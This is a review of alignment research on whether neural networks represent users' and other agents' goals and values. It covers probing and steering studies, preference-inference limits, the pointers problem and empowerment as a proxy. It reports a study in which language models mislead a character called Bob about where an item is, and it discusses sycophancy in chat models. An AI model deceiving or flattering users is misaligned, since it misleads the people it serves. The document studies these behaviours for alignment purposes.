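The team had difficulty even establishing what the model's guess about the user was. Requests for a story about the user nearly always produced a female character, whoever the user was. The team found only two requests that revealed the smaller model's guess about gender, and none that worked for the larger model or for other attributes in PRISM.

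The decoder transferred fairly well to attributes outside its training data. It usually did at least as well as asking an open question, except on country, occupation and religion in the self-descriptions. Linear probes trained on the same kind of synthetic data transferred less well than a decoder trained on all the attributes, though the probes received activations from only five positions in the text.

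To test whether the decoder had found something the model uses, the team adjusted the activations in 20 small steps to change the decoder's answer, then checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. With a decoder that read every layer, the model's guess about the user's gender changed with the decoder's. A decoder that read a single middle layer had read attributes about equally well, but the adjustments that changed its answer changed little of what the model acted on, and the model's behaviour stayed largely the same. Such a mismatch would be a serious problem in a proxy that a successor tries to satisfy.

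Another test used edits derived from circuit tracing instead of from the decoder. The researchers found 14 neurons that pushed the smaller model towards guessing that the user was from France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening each set made the model more likely to name that country. Both decoders tracked the change reasonably closely, even though neither had been trained on such edits. The prompt stayed the same, so the decoders must have been responding to the activations, not just inferring the answer from the user's words.

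These circuits may be difficult to extract. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes similar tracing on the summary-box task and notes that the model's inferences about a user do not appear at a fixed position in the text. Anyone extracting them would first have to find them in each conversation, as with the beliefs of story characters.

### Guesses from ordinary conversation

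Prompts with explicit cues about the user can also be a poor guide to how a model represents real users. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that opened with such a cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations, and two other models showed a similar drop. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on other natural conversations. The labels for these conversations were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so even a perfect score would show only that the probe matched those answers.

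Holmov and colleagues also built a tool for both reading and changing the model's guesses. It takes 4,096 activations from the end of a conversation, compresses them to 128 numbers, and adds the result to a second copy of the same model:

v = A h_conversation

h_new = h_copy + B v.

The second copy is never given the conversation. Training adjusts the matrices A and B until this copy answers questions about the user as the first copy would, so v has to contain the guess. The researchers then shifted v from the average for one answer, such as "male", towards the average for another. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78 per cent of answers about the target attribute, compared with 21 per cent for similar edits to the full activations and 13 per cent for random edits.

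But the edits also changed 37 per cent of answers about other attributes, so the network's representations of different user attributes are not fully separate. The directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were almost the same. The direction for good intentions may therefore represent whether the user is generally friendly or hostile, rather than the user's intent specifically. Editing it changed how often the model refused requests, so it does affect behaviour.

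In all three models, about 80 per cent of v was the same for every user. The probes classified this shared part as a middle-income European man with no political leanings, a neutral mood and good intentions, though only the classification of his intentions had high confidence. A proxy built from such vectors might serve this default user whenever it had little evidence about the real one.

The models represented differences between users in partly compatible ways. After the researchers rotated one model's vectors to fit another's, the second model's guess changed to match the first model's in 53 to 54 per cent of cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation.

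### What the sender wants from a message

What a user wants from a particular message is closer to a goal than any demographic trait is. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or an honest evaluation. The messages in each pair ended in the same words and differed only in an earlier clause, where the sender said either that they were proud of the thing or that they wanted to hear its flaws.

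Kwon wrote eight versions of each clause and tested the probes on versions they had not seen. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 74 per cent at layer 6 to 100 per cent at layer 24. A classifier that saw only which words the message contained did no better than chance. Kwon then varied the messages to rule out simpler explanations:

| What the messages were like | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy from words alone (%) |
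|---|---|---|
| Sender states the intention, in new wording | 100 | 46–48 |
| Both kinds of message contain a request | 90–100 | 69 |
| Context only implies the intention | 87–95 | 65 |
| Context implies a wish for support or for practical help | 71–86 | 57 |

The second row matters because only people who wanted an evaluation made an explicit request in the original messages, so a probe could have been detecting the request itself. In the third row, the sender might mention that the object is a birthday present for their mother, or that it is going into a portfolio. Birthdays are a warmer subject than portfolios, so Kwon also trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy was 83 per cent on Qwen2.5-3B but 63 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, so warmth may explain part of the Llama result.

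All six models tested represented the sender's stated intention, but three of them often failed to act on it. When the sender wanted recognition, these three held back from offering feedback only 57 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 82 to 93 per cent for the other three. Editing activations along a learned direction raised the first three to between 85 and 98 per cent. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe already identified the intention perfectly at layer 24, but edits there had almost no effect, while edits at layer 28 worked every time.

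The edit was imprecise, because it also suppressed feedback that people had asked for. In the two Qwen models, such feedback fell from around 80 per cent of replies to around 10 per cent. On Qwen2.5-3B, the learned direction had a larger effect than any of 48 random directions, but the closest random direction came within one reply out of 24. For support and practical help, random directions worked as well as the learned one, so although that intention can be read from the model, the test does not show that the model uses it.

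Kwon's probes detect a momentary intention, and the labels come from how Kwon wrote the messages, not from asking real senders. Someone who mentions a birthday present might still want to know that the roof leaks, so when the intention is only implied, a probe is correct if it matches the usual interpretation of such a message.

The gap between what a network represents and how it acts is fairly good news for Cannell, because the network may hold better information about people than its answers suggest. The probes also reached 99 per cent on two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so predicting text seems to be enough for a network to learn to distinguish these intentions.

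### Assumptions behind flattering answers

A chat model can also be consistently wrong about what people want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that this explains some sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They asked models to describe the person who wrote a message and to score that person from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as seeking validation, seeking information and being in the right. For messages about personal conflicts and dilemmas, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions.

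A model's description may not match what happens inside it, so the team trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models. Adding the direction for an assumption such as "seeking emotional support" generally made answers more validating, while adding the direction for seeking information made them less so. Unexpectedly, adding the direction for seeking objectivity made answers vaguer. The edits had little effect on whether models corrected factual mistakes.

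It is unclear whether these directions represent the Llama models' own assumptions, because many of the scores came from other models, including Gemini and GPT-4o. A probe may predict Gemini's score from Llama's activations only because those activations preserve the message and the probe can compute the score from it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions might capture related features of the language, and that their tests do not establish a unique internal assumption.

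The largest models' scores agreed with human annotators' judgments of 90 messages at about 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators were also guessing about strangers, so this measures how well the two sets of guesses match, not how accurately the models judged the senders.

Another experiment suggests why models might overestimate how much users want reassurance. Crowdworkers read posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One group thought of the posts as addressed to other people and chose comfort or reassurance as the main thing sought in 68 per cent of cases. The other group imagined putting the question to an AI system and expected comfort or reassurance in 54 per cent. The models' assumptions were closer to the first group's answers. The two groups answered differently worded questions, which could account for part of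 the gap, but a further task with more similar wording also found that people wanted more information and practical help from AI than from other people.

A language model may therefore have learned a fairly good model of what people want from one another and applied it to people who want something else from a machine. Cannell's simulated worlds could have the same problem, since their inhabitants would mostly deal with each other. A proxy trained there might represent the inhabitants accurately and still misjudge what people want from a powerful AI system.

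### Directions built from a user's feedback

A preference should show up in more than one conversation. Someone who always wants the steps of an argument will ask for them when discussing tax and again when discussing football. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, used this repetition to build a direction for each user. They compared the activations for the model's first reply in a conversation with those for a later reply, after the user had responded to the first one:

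d = h_later reply − h_first reply.

The difference contains whatever the user asked to change, along with the subject of the conversation and anything else that shifted. To keep what recurs, the method averages the differences over the user's S conversations, then adds the average to the activations when the same user asks something new:

v_user = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_S) / S

h_new = h + α v_user.

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The model's weights stay the same, and nobody has to describe the preference in words.

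The team tested the method on 40 simulated users, each a language model playing a person with a public LinkedIn profile. Each user held 60 conversations with the model under study. On ten new topics per user, a different language model read the profile and judged which of two replies that person would prefer. These judgments were used to compute Elo ratings, as in chess. With the best settings, the rating rose from 1364 to 1605 on Qwen3-8B and from 1342 to 1592 on Qwen3-32B. Under the Elo formula, a lead of that size means winning about 80 per cent of comparisons, so the directions carry over to new topics.

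Much less of the improvement seems to be specific to the user. For five of the users, the team compared each user's own direction with other people's. The user's own direction led by 32 to 72 rating points on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger one, which corresponds to winning roughly 55 to 65 per cent of comparisons. A large part of the gain probably comes from something all the directions share, although the exact share can't be calculated because the ratings come from separate sets of comparisons. Each direction points from a first reply towards a revised one, and most people may prefer revised replies.

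Reversing a user's direction also made replies much less popular, by about 240 points on the smaller model and 282 on the larger. The sign of the direction therefore matters, but the direction may not be specific to that user, because reversing a generally useful change would have a similar effect.

Another limitation is that the users were simulated from LinkedIn profiles, which list jobs and qualifications but don't describe how someone likes questions answered. The model playing the user had to make up preferences to suit the profile, and so did the judge. The directions may therefore capture what language models expect an accountant or a surgeon to like, which may differ from what real accountants and surgeons like.

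Of the studies described here, *UPSHIFT* comes closest to finding a lasting preference, but that preference is about the model's replies. Someone may prefer confident, flattering answers and still value the truth. A single direction also cannot represent a preference that depends on the task, such as wanting detail about medicine and brevity about everything else. Each direction is estimated for one version of one model, and Wang and colleagues warn that developers may have to re-estimate it after an update, so they could not simply add it to a successor.

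## Whether a representation stands for another agent's values

Suppose a probe reads a partner's favourite fruit from a network's activations, and editing those activations changes which gate the network opens. The network then encodes something about the partner and uses it. But the activations might represent the network's own goal, or something that predicts the partner's behaviour without being what the partner values. And if the network learned about the partner only by watching it, the behaviour may not have been enough to determine the partner's values.

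### Modelling others with one's own policy

Cannell suspects that minds use themselves as templates for others. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that do this by design. Each agent knows its own goal but not its partner's. Its network takes the state of the game, the agent's goal and a guess at the partner's goal, and outputs a probability for each move. To predict the partner, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position with the two goals swapped:

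own move = f(own position, own goal, guessed goal; θ)

partner's move = f(partner's position, guessed goal, own goal; θ)

The weights θ are the same in both lines. When the partner moves, the agent keeps θ fixed and adjusts the guess, usually in ten small steps, to make the observed move more probable. In effect, it searches for the goal that would have led it to make the same move.

In one of the three test games, two players collect coins of three colours, and each has one colour as its goal. Both earn reward for coins of either player's colour and lose some for coins of the third. The agents collected more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour, so they often identified the partner's goal early enough to act on it. Across the three games, the agents settled on the right guess about their partner's goal in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

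In this design, only the guess about the partner's goal is specific to the partner, and the agent chooses it from a list of goals that the researchers wrote in advance. The agent uses its own weights to turn either goal into moves, so the same neurons process its own goal at one moment and the partner's at the next. Extracting those weights would therefore yield the agent's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing moves. The guess alone would be a label such as "colour 2", which means nothing without the weights.

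The method also assumes that the partner acts as the agent would. A partner that tries to walk as little as possible may take the nearest coin whatever its colour, and the agent could then infer the wrong goal. In another game, one player has to hold a door open for the other, and agents could infer a partner's goal only once they had learned to play both roles. Raileanu and colleagues chose to share the weights, so their results show that sharing can work but not that networks do it on their own.

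### Making self and other more alike

Some researchers want more sharing, because they hope it will make models more honest. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, fine-tuned three language models on pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Training reduced the difference between the activations A at one layer:

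loss = average of (A_self − A_other)²

In the main test, Bob asks the model which room holds an expensive item that the model is also trying to steal. The three models sent him to the wrong room in 74, 100 and 100 per cent of cases before training, and in 17, 9 and 3 per cent afterwards. Asking the untrained models to be honest made almost no difference. The training didn't always carry over to new stories, though. In a treasure hunt, the smallest model still misled Bob almost every time.

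The models could still distinguish their own view from Bob's. When Bob had seen an object in a different place than they had, the models correctly answered where he thought it was in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. But this tests beliefs, and the paper has no equivalent test for goals. The models may send Bob to the right room because they have become more honest, or because they now answer as if they were choosing a room for themselves.

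This kind of training might work against Cannell's plan. A probe can pick out Bob's goal only if the network represents it differently from its own goal, and the training reduces such differences.

Even without overlap training, a network may represent another's perspective less reliably than its own. Zhu and colleagues' probes distinguished what was true in a story from what a character believed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that representations of the all-knowing reader's view stay fairly stable when the prompt is reworded, while representations of a character's beliefs shift even when the rewording shouldn't matter.

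### Finding an agent's own goal

Researchers need a way to find a network's own goal to distinguish it from another agent's. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Probes predicted what each square contained, including the model's own position and the goal.

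A small neural network used as a probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. On mazes where this probe reached 76 per cent, a linear probe reached only 39. The probes located the goal roughly, often marking several squares around it. After the model reasoned in writing about its next move, its activations revealed less about the maze and more about the move.

The decoded maps helped to distinguish mistaken beliefs about the maze from a lack of purpose. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the probe's map. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal with a mistaken idea of the maze's layout.

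However, the prompt contains the goal's location, so the probe might work just as well if the model were instructed to avoid that square. Testing this would help show whether the probe detects a goal or only a place. The model's behaviour was also ambiguous. When the maze contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and when one of two equally short routes contained a key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games.

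Editing the model's representations was harder than reading them. Patching changed the model's moves only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the words describing the maze or just before the answer.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found something similar with the same model in a maze with a locked door. They could predict from the activations how firmly the model favoured one move. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal size. Replacing the activations for the last 12 words or word fragments of the reasoning with those from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases at best. Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. When the model gave the eventual move a probability below 0.7, adding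 one sentence recommending its second choice always switched its preference.

Even in a small maze where the researchers set the goal themselves, they could not find a compact representation that controlled the model's pursuit of it. Neither study had a second agent in the maze, so neither shows whether the model would have represented another agent's goal separately from its own.

### An experiment that separates self from other

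Researchers could test this with the version of the fruit game in which the network also collects fruit. They would tell the network which fruit to collect and choose the partner's fruit independently, so that all four combinations were equally common. If the two players instead wanted the same fruit in 90 per cent of games, a probe that read only the network's own goal would be right about the partner's goal 90 per cent of the time. With independent goals, it would be right half the time.

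The researchers would then look for one set of directions for each goal and patch each set separately, recording both which fruit the network collects and which gate it opens. The pattern of changes would show how the network stores the goals:

| How the network stores the goals | Patching its own goal changes | Patching what it stores about the partner changes |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | Fruit collected | Gate opened |
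| In one shared place | Both | Both |
| Its own goal, and whether the partner's is the same | Both | Gate opened |

The network in the last row has all the information it needs about the partner, but no single direction stands for "the partner wants apples", because that depends on combining two other facts. A linear probe for the partner's goal could therefore fail, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the network had no agent model. A proxy taken from such a network would also have to include the network's own goal.

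Separate activations can still depend on shared weights, as they do in Raileanu and colleagues' agents, so researchers would also need to remove parts of the network and check which abilities it loses. If the network can neither pursue its own fruit nor predict its partner's moves without a certain part, that part serves both purposes, and reusing it in a successor would also carry over some of the network's own decision-making. None of the experiments described so far includes this full set of tests.

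### What "value" might mean

Even if a representation clearly belongs to the partner, it may not represent what the partner values. Cannell's word "utility" could cover several things, and a helpful successor would treat them differently. Consider a man who is trying to give up smoking and gets up at night to look for matches:

| What a proxy might represent | In this case | What a successor might do |
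|---|---|---|
| Current goal | Finding the matches | Hand him the matches |
| Reward | Relief from the craving | Supply cigarettes |
| Long-run value | All the relief he can expect from his present situation | Keep him where cigarettes are easy to get |
| Endorsed preference | Giving up smoking | Help him resist |

Reward measures how good an outcome is when it occurs. Long-run value is the total reward an agent can expect from a situation s, with later rewards counting for less:

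V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number below 1. If an apple is worth 1 point and γ is 0.9, standing three steps from the apple has a value of 0.73. If someone builds a wall that makes the walk ten steps long, the value falls to 0.35, although the partner likes apples as much as before. A proxy for reward would therefore transfer better than a proxy for long-run value, which could be accurate in the world where the network learned it but wrong in a world with a different layout.

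Predicting what an agent will do mostly requires knowing its current goal. The subgoals that Kobayashi and colleagues decoded were current goals. The preferences that the ToMnet learned are closer to reward because they held across episodes, as are the lasting preferences about a chatbot's replies that *UPSHIFT* looked for. A network would have to learn about endorsed preferences from situations where they affect behavior, such as when the man throws away his cigarettes the next morning.

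An agent that learns to predict another's moves may not learn even that agent's current goal. Raileanu and colleagues compared their agents with two that learned to predict their partner's next move. Both predicted about half the moves correctly, well above the one in five expected from guessing randomly among five moves. Yet in the coin game they collected as many coins of the useless third colour as of their partner's colour, so they had learned something about how the partner moved but couldn't use it to help the partner.

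### Opponents described by their effect on the learner

A network trained for its own reward might represent other agents only by how they will affect that reward. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a representation in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the most useful description of an opponent's intention depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, it helps to know the opponent's next move, while in chess it helps to know where the game is heading.

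The agent has four modules, which learn to predict the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently sees, the future state of the game, and the agent's own future reward. Another module learns how much weight to give each. In two of the four test games, the module for the agent's own future reward mattered most. The full system generally matched or beat earlier methods. A linear probe on the reward module identified the agent's opponent more accurately than a probe on an untrained network.

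The probe shows that the reward module carries information about opponents, but not that it represents what they want. The module's training objective rewards information shared with the agent's future return. Suppose a partner is equally likely to want apples or berries, and the agent earns one point either way. The partner's preference then contains no information about the agent's return, so the objective does not reward the module for representing it. Two opponents could also reduce the agent's return by the same amount while wanting different things. In a predator-prey game, one might want to catch the agent and another might want the corner where the agent is hiding.

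The researchers consider this filtering an advantage because it drops details that don't affect the agent's reward. For Cannell's purposes, those details might be the ones worth extracting. The other three modules may preserve some of them, but the tests on the learned representations cover opponent identity and each module's contribution, not opponents' goals. The probe also identified opponents from a fixed set, so its success is only weak evidence of what the module would represent about an opponent outside that set.

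### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a network has every reason to learn what its partner wants, but can only watch it. The partner's behaviour may still fit several answers. In the following example, each step costs the partner one point:

| Partner | Value of apples | Value of berries | Choice when both are equally near | Choice when apples are three steps further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
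| A | 1 | 0 | Apples | Berries |
| B | 10 | 0 | Apples | Apples |

Someone who sees only the first situation can't tell A from B. The second situation distinguishes them, because the extra walk leaves A with −2 points for apples and B with 7. More varied situations can resolve such ambiguity, which is another reason to train networks in varied worlds.

B's behaviour also leaves the scale of its values ambiguous in every situation, because B would act the same if all its rewards and penalties were doubled. This is harmless for a single agent, since the ranking of outcomes stays the same. But a successor serving two people couldn't tell from their behaviour how to weigh one person's wants against the other's.

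Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a more serious problem. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part a *planner*, and it includes all of a person's biases:

behaviour = planner(reward).

An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. Now imagine partner C, who has B's rewards with every sign reversed. Apples are worth −10, berries are worth 0, and each step earns a point. C also always chooses the worst available option. When apples are three steps further away, they give C a total of −7, so C takes the apples, just as B does. The same happens in every possible grid. If p is B's planner and R is B's reward, C's planner is defined by

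(−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R).

A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R therefore behave identically, and no further observation can separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out C, however absurd it seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both signs adds very little to the program, so C is about as simple as B. Other strange explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and acts purely from habit. In another, the person's reward is 1 for doing whatever they happen to do and 0 for anything else.

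A realistic account of a human is probably much longer. It would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, but the result about signs is proven for any programming language in which reversing the signs is easy.

B and C give the same predictions, so a network that only predicts doesn't need to distinguish between them. It could also predict from a rule of thumb alone, such as the one about partners who turn left at the first corner. The difference between B and C matters once a successor tries to increase the number that the proxy computes, because with C's rewards the successor would keep the partner away from apples.

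### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge each other's wants fairly well, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions which don't come from observation alone, and that an AI system needs similar ones. A common assumption is that people are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward).

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If apples are worth 1, berries 0 and β is 2, the person picks apples 88 per cent of the time. A value of −1 for apples and a β of −2 give the same 88 per cent, because the two minus signs cancel. An observer can rule out the second explanation by requiring β to be positive, but the person's behaviour provides no evidence for that requirement.

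Okcu and colleagues made this assumption, with β set to 1, when they inferred GPT-OSS-20B's values from its moves. Each move was a choice among four. Their model correctly predicted 45 per cent of new moves using activations from after the written reasoning, and 29 per cent using activations from before it. They describe the result as an inferred preference structure, not GPT-OSS-20B's true value function.

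The assumption also fails predictably, because people's mistakes are often systematic. If someone repeatedly does something they regret, an observer who expects only random mistakes will conclude that they like doing it. For example, a smoker who regrets smoking would seem to value cigarettes more than health.

Raileanu and colleagues build a different assumption into their agents, that the partner plans the way the agent does. An agent that pursues goals will therefore model its partner as pursuing goals too, which rules out partner C. The shared policy makes self and other hard to separate, but it also helps to determine what the other wants.

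Researchers could also use Cannell's simulated worlds. If they know what rewards the inhabitants were trained on and how well the inhabitants pursue them, they can label the inhabitants' goals and check the sign of any proxy. These labels would be less reliable if the inhabitants had learned goals of their own during training. Nobody has such labels for real people. Researchers could ask people what they want, but they would need assumptions about when to believe the answers.

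Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything and maximises utility perfectly, and if the observer can design new situations for it. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, and people clearly don't. People also care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI system has to predict the rest of a person's values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

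### The pointers problem

A person's values may also involve concepts that the network doesn't have. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people value things as they appear in their own model of the world. They care about trees, friends and strangers' happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. In statistics, such inferred quantities are *latent variables*. If a person's latent variables are z₁, z₂ and so on, the person's utility has the form

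u(z₁, z₂, z₃, …).

Someone who hopes that a missing friend is living happily abroad wants the friend to actually be happy, not just a cheerful postcard saying so. They may never find out, and may be unable to help. Their behaviour depends on their estimate of the friend's happiness, and if they can't affect that happiness, their choices may not show that they care at all. Wentworth's point therefore applies even to a perfectly rational person.

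To help, in the sense of increasing u, an AI system needs to know what the z's refer to. Some may refer to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that relies on the person's model of the world will make that model's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the quantities the person cares about. Wentworth uses the name "pointers problem" for the problem of finding what those quantities correspond to, and in this post he considers it the main conceptual obstacle to alignment.

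A follow-up by another author, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), separates this from the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Even if someone knew a person's values exactly, an AI system with different concepts would not automatically know how to act on them. In the post's example, people talk about depression as one underlying condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose an AI system represents all those problems and their links but has no single variable for depression. It could try to make people believe that depression had been cured, which is not what they want, or it could adopt their simpler picture and lose the understanding that made it useful.

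The post suggests a third option, in which an AI system could use its own model, provided that people have good reason to believe its estimates track what they care about. People can similarly trust an expert to judge how depressed someone is, even when they don't understand the expert's theory. Under this option, the people concerned judge whether a concept has been translated well, and they could be wrong.

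For Cannell's proposal, this affects how much researchers have to extract. A circuit that represents "the partner wants apples" is useful only together with whatever recognises apples. For a value such as honesty or a friend's happiness, the proxy would need a good part of the person's way of seeing the world, or the successor would need matching concepts of its own. (Empowerment might partly avoid this difficulty, since it doesn't depend on what the agent wants.)

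### Might networks and people share the same concepts?

The pointers problem would be easier if different minds tended to learn the same concepts. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which Wentworth (2021) set out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, is that they mostly do. To predict how a gas will affect something far away, a system needs the gas's temperature and pressure but not the position of every molecule. Anything that learns to predict gases efficiently, whether a person or a neural network, should therefore learn about temperature. Wentworth proposes that most of the things people care about are concepts of this sort.

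The hypothesis is about the inputs to human values. It could hold for the concepts "friend", "pain" and "promise" even if a network had no representation of how much anyone minds a broken promise.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which a concept will translate from one agent's model to another's. For two observations X₁ and X₂, an exact natural latent Λ has to meet two of them. Each observation alone must be enough to work out Λ,

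Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂),

and once Λ is known, the observations must tell nothing more about each other.

In the fruit game, X₁ and X₂ could be recordings of the same partner in two different games. If each recording clearly shows which fruit the partner wants, and the games have nothing else in common, then the partner's favourite fruit is a natural latent. A network and a human observer who both model the recordings well should then have concepts that translate into each other.

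But such latents don't always exist, and interesting ones usually satisfy the conditions only approximately. If a partner sometimes takes the nearest fruit, one recording may not reveal its favourite. An endorsed preference that rarely affects behaviour would be even harder to recover. A natural latent also wouldn't show whether B or C is correct, since both explanations agree on which partners collect apples and differ only on whether apples are good for those partners.

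Whether networks converge on human concepts is partly an empirical question, and the hypothesis that they do has weaker versions. A reader commenting under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguishes useful abstractions from unique ones, since several different sets of concepts might all predict well, as rival scientific theories sometimes do. The commenter remains optimistic because a network could learn many useful concepts, including the human ones. Researchers would then still have to identify the human ones.

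*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares the convergence of concepts to evolution. Sharks and dolphins look alike because both had to swim fast, although their ancestors were very different. Systems that learn in similar environments under similar pressures may likewise arrive at similar concepts. According to the post, such agreement can be real and still break down when the architecture, training or optimisation changes. For example, a network trained among simulated villagers might share their concept of a fair trade because it had to trade with them, but a successor trained for other work might not share it.

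## Empowerment as a simpler quantity to look for

If someone's values are hard to locate in a network, a successor might do better with a quantity that doesn't depend on what the person wants. Cannell suggests empowerment, which is roughly the range of options a person has. A woman with a key to the garden has more options than one without, whether or not she likes gardens. An AI system could help by finding her the key, without knowing what she would do in the garden.

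### Measuring options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined empowerment as the information capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the world, to its sensors:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, and O is what the agent observes afterwards. H(O) is the uncertainty about the observation before the action is known, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) of actions. This maximum only measures the agent's situation, and the agent need not choose its actions according to the maximizing distribution.

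Suppose an agent on a grid can stay put or move one square north, south, east or west, and observes which square it ends up on. In the open, the five actions lead to five squares, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so the agent can reach only three squares (1.58 bits). Over two steps, it can reach 13 squares from the open (3.70 bits) and six from the corner (2.58 bits).

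Empowerment depends on how reliably the agent can choose which square it reaches, as well as on how many it can reach. On a slippery floor, it might land on the intended square 80 per cent of the time and on each of the other four 5 per cent of the time. It can still reach five squares, but its empowerment falls to 1.20 bits. If the floor moved it at random regardless of its action, its empowerment would be zero.

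Later papers usually define empowerment using the state of the world instead of the agent's observation. Cannell thinks this is probably more robust, because an agent in front of a mirror sees every movement it makes and so has high empowerment by the original definition, even though it has very little power.

### Why options might stand in for values

Cannell's argument rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals want many of the same things along the way. Someone who hopes to sail round the world and someone who hopes to write an opera both benefit from health, money and free time. An AI system could provide these without knowing which goal each person had.

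He also applies the argument to long-run value. As γ, the discount factor for later rewards, approaches 1, the plan that maximises empowerment should approach the plan that maximises value. He attributes this to instrumental convergence but doesn't prove it, and he accepts that it holds only for some kinds of values.

An assistant that maximises empowerment can serve people badly if its time horizon is too long or too short. Suppose a restaurant meal is worth 10 points to someone now, and saving the money instead is worth one extra point in every later year. If the person discounts points by a factor of γ per year, saving is worth γ/(1 − γ) points, which is 4 when γ is 0.8 and 19 when γ is 0.95. The first person should buy the meal and the second should save, but an AI system that maximised long-run empowerment would steer both towards saving. In the experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues,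 an assistant that planned only a few steps ahead blocked another agent's way into a narrow tunnel because the agent would have had few options inside. An assistant that planned further ahead let the agent through to the reward at the end.

The argument also assumes that people want to go on existing. A dead person has no empowerment, so the measure always scores survival above death, even for someone who has decided to refuse further treatment. Cannell accepts that empowerment doesn't match the values of people who want to die, but argues that a fully aligned system would prevent suicide anyway, since the wish usually comes from suffering that the person would rather have relieved. That reply is reasonable for treatable illness, but it doesn't cover every considered decision about the end of life.

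Finally, the system has to recognise the same person in its predictions of the future. Cannell replies that a selfish AI would also have to recognise itself in its predictions, so capable systems will have to solve this problem anyway.

In the comments on his empowerment post, Cannell pictures designers supplying an empowerment estimator, because he doesn't expect the network to learn the concept itself. They would connect the estimator to the parts of the learned world model that represent other people. Researchers would then need to find where the model represents those people, their possible actions and the consequences, but they wouldn't need to find an empowerment circuit. They would still face the circuit grounding problem, though their target may be easier to recognise than someone's values.

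### Estimating someone else's empowerment

An exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. With five possible actions, there are almost ten million sequences of ten actions. Researchers have therefore tried several approximations.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with a reward that included the person's empowerment. On a small grid, they sampled 1,000 action sequences and took the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. Counting doesn't work when positions are continuous, because almost every outcome is then different, so they used the spread of the outcomes instead:

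estimate(s) = variance of the final states reached from s in random trials.

The variance of final states is only a rough substitute for empowerment. An agent that can reach only positions −10 and 10 has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 100, while one that can reach −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 has 2.32 bits but a variance of 2. The estimate also assumes that random disturbances are small and the same everywhere, since strong wind would spread out the final states without giving the agent more control.

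The empowerment estimate still helped people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft. Twenty participants played with an AI copilot. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's training included the estimate, and 17 per cent when it didn't.

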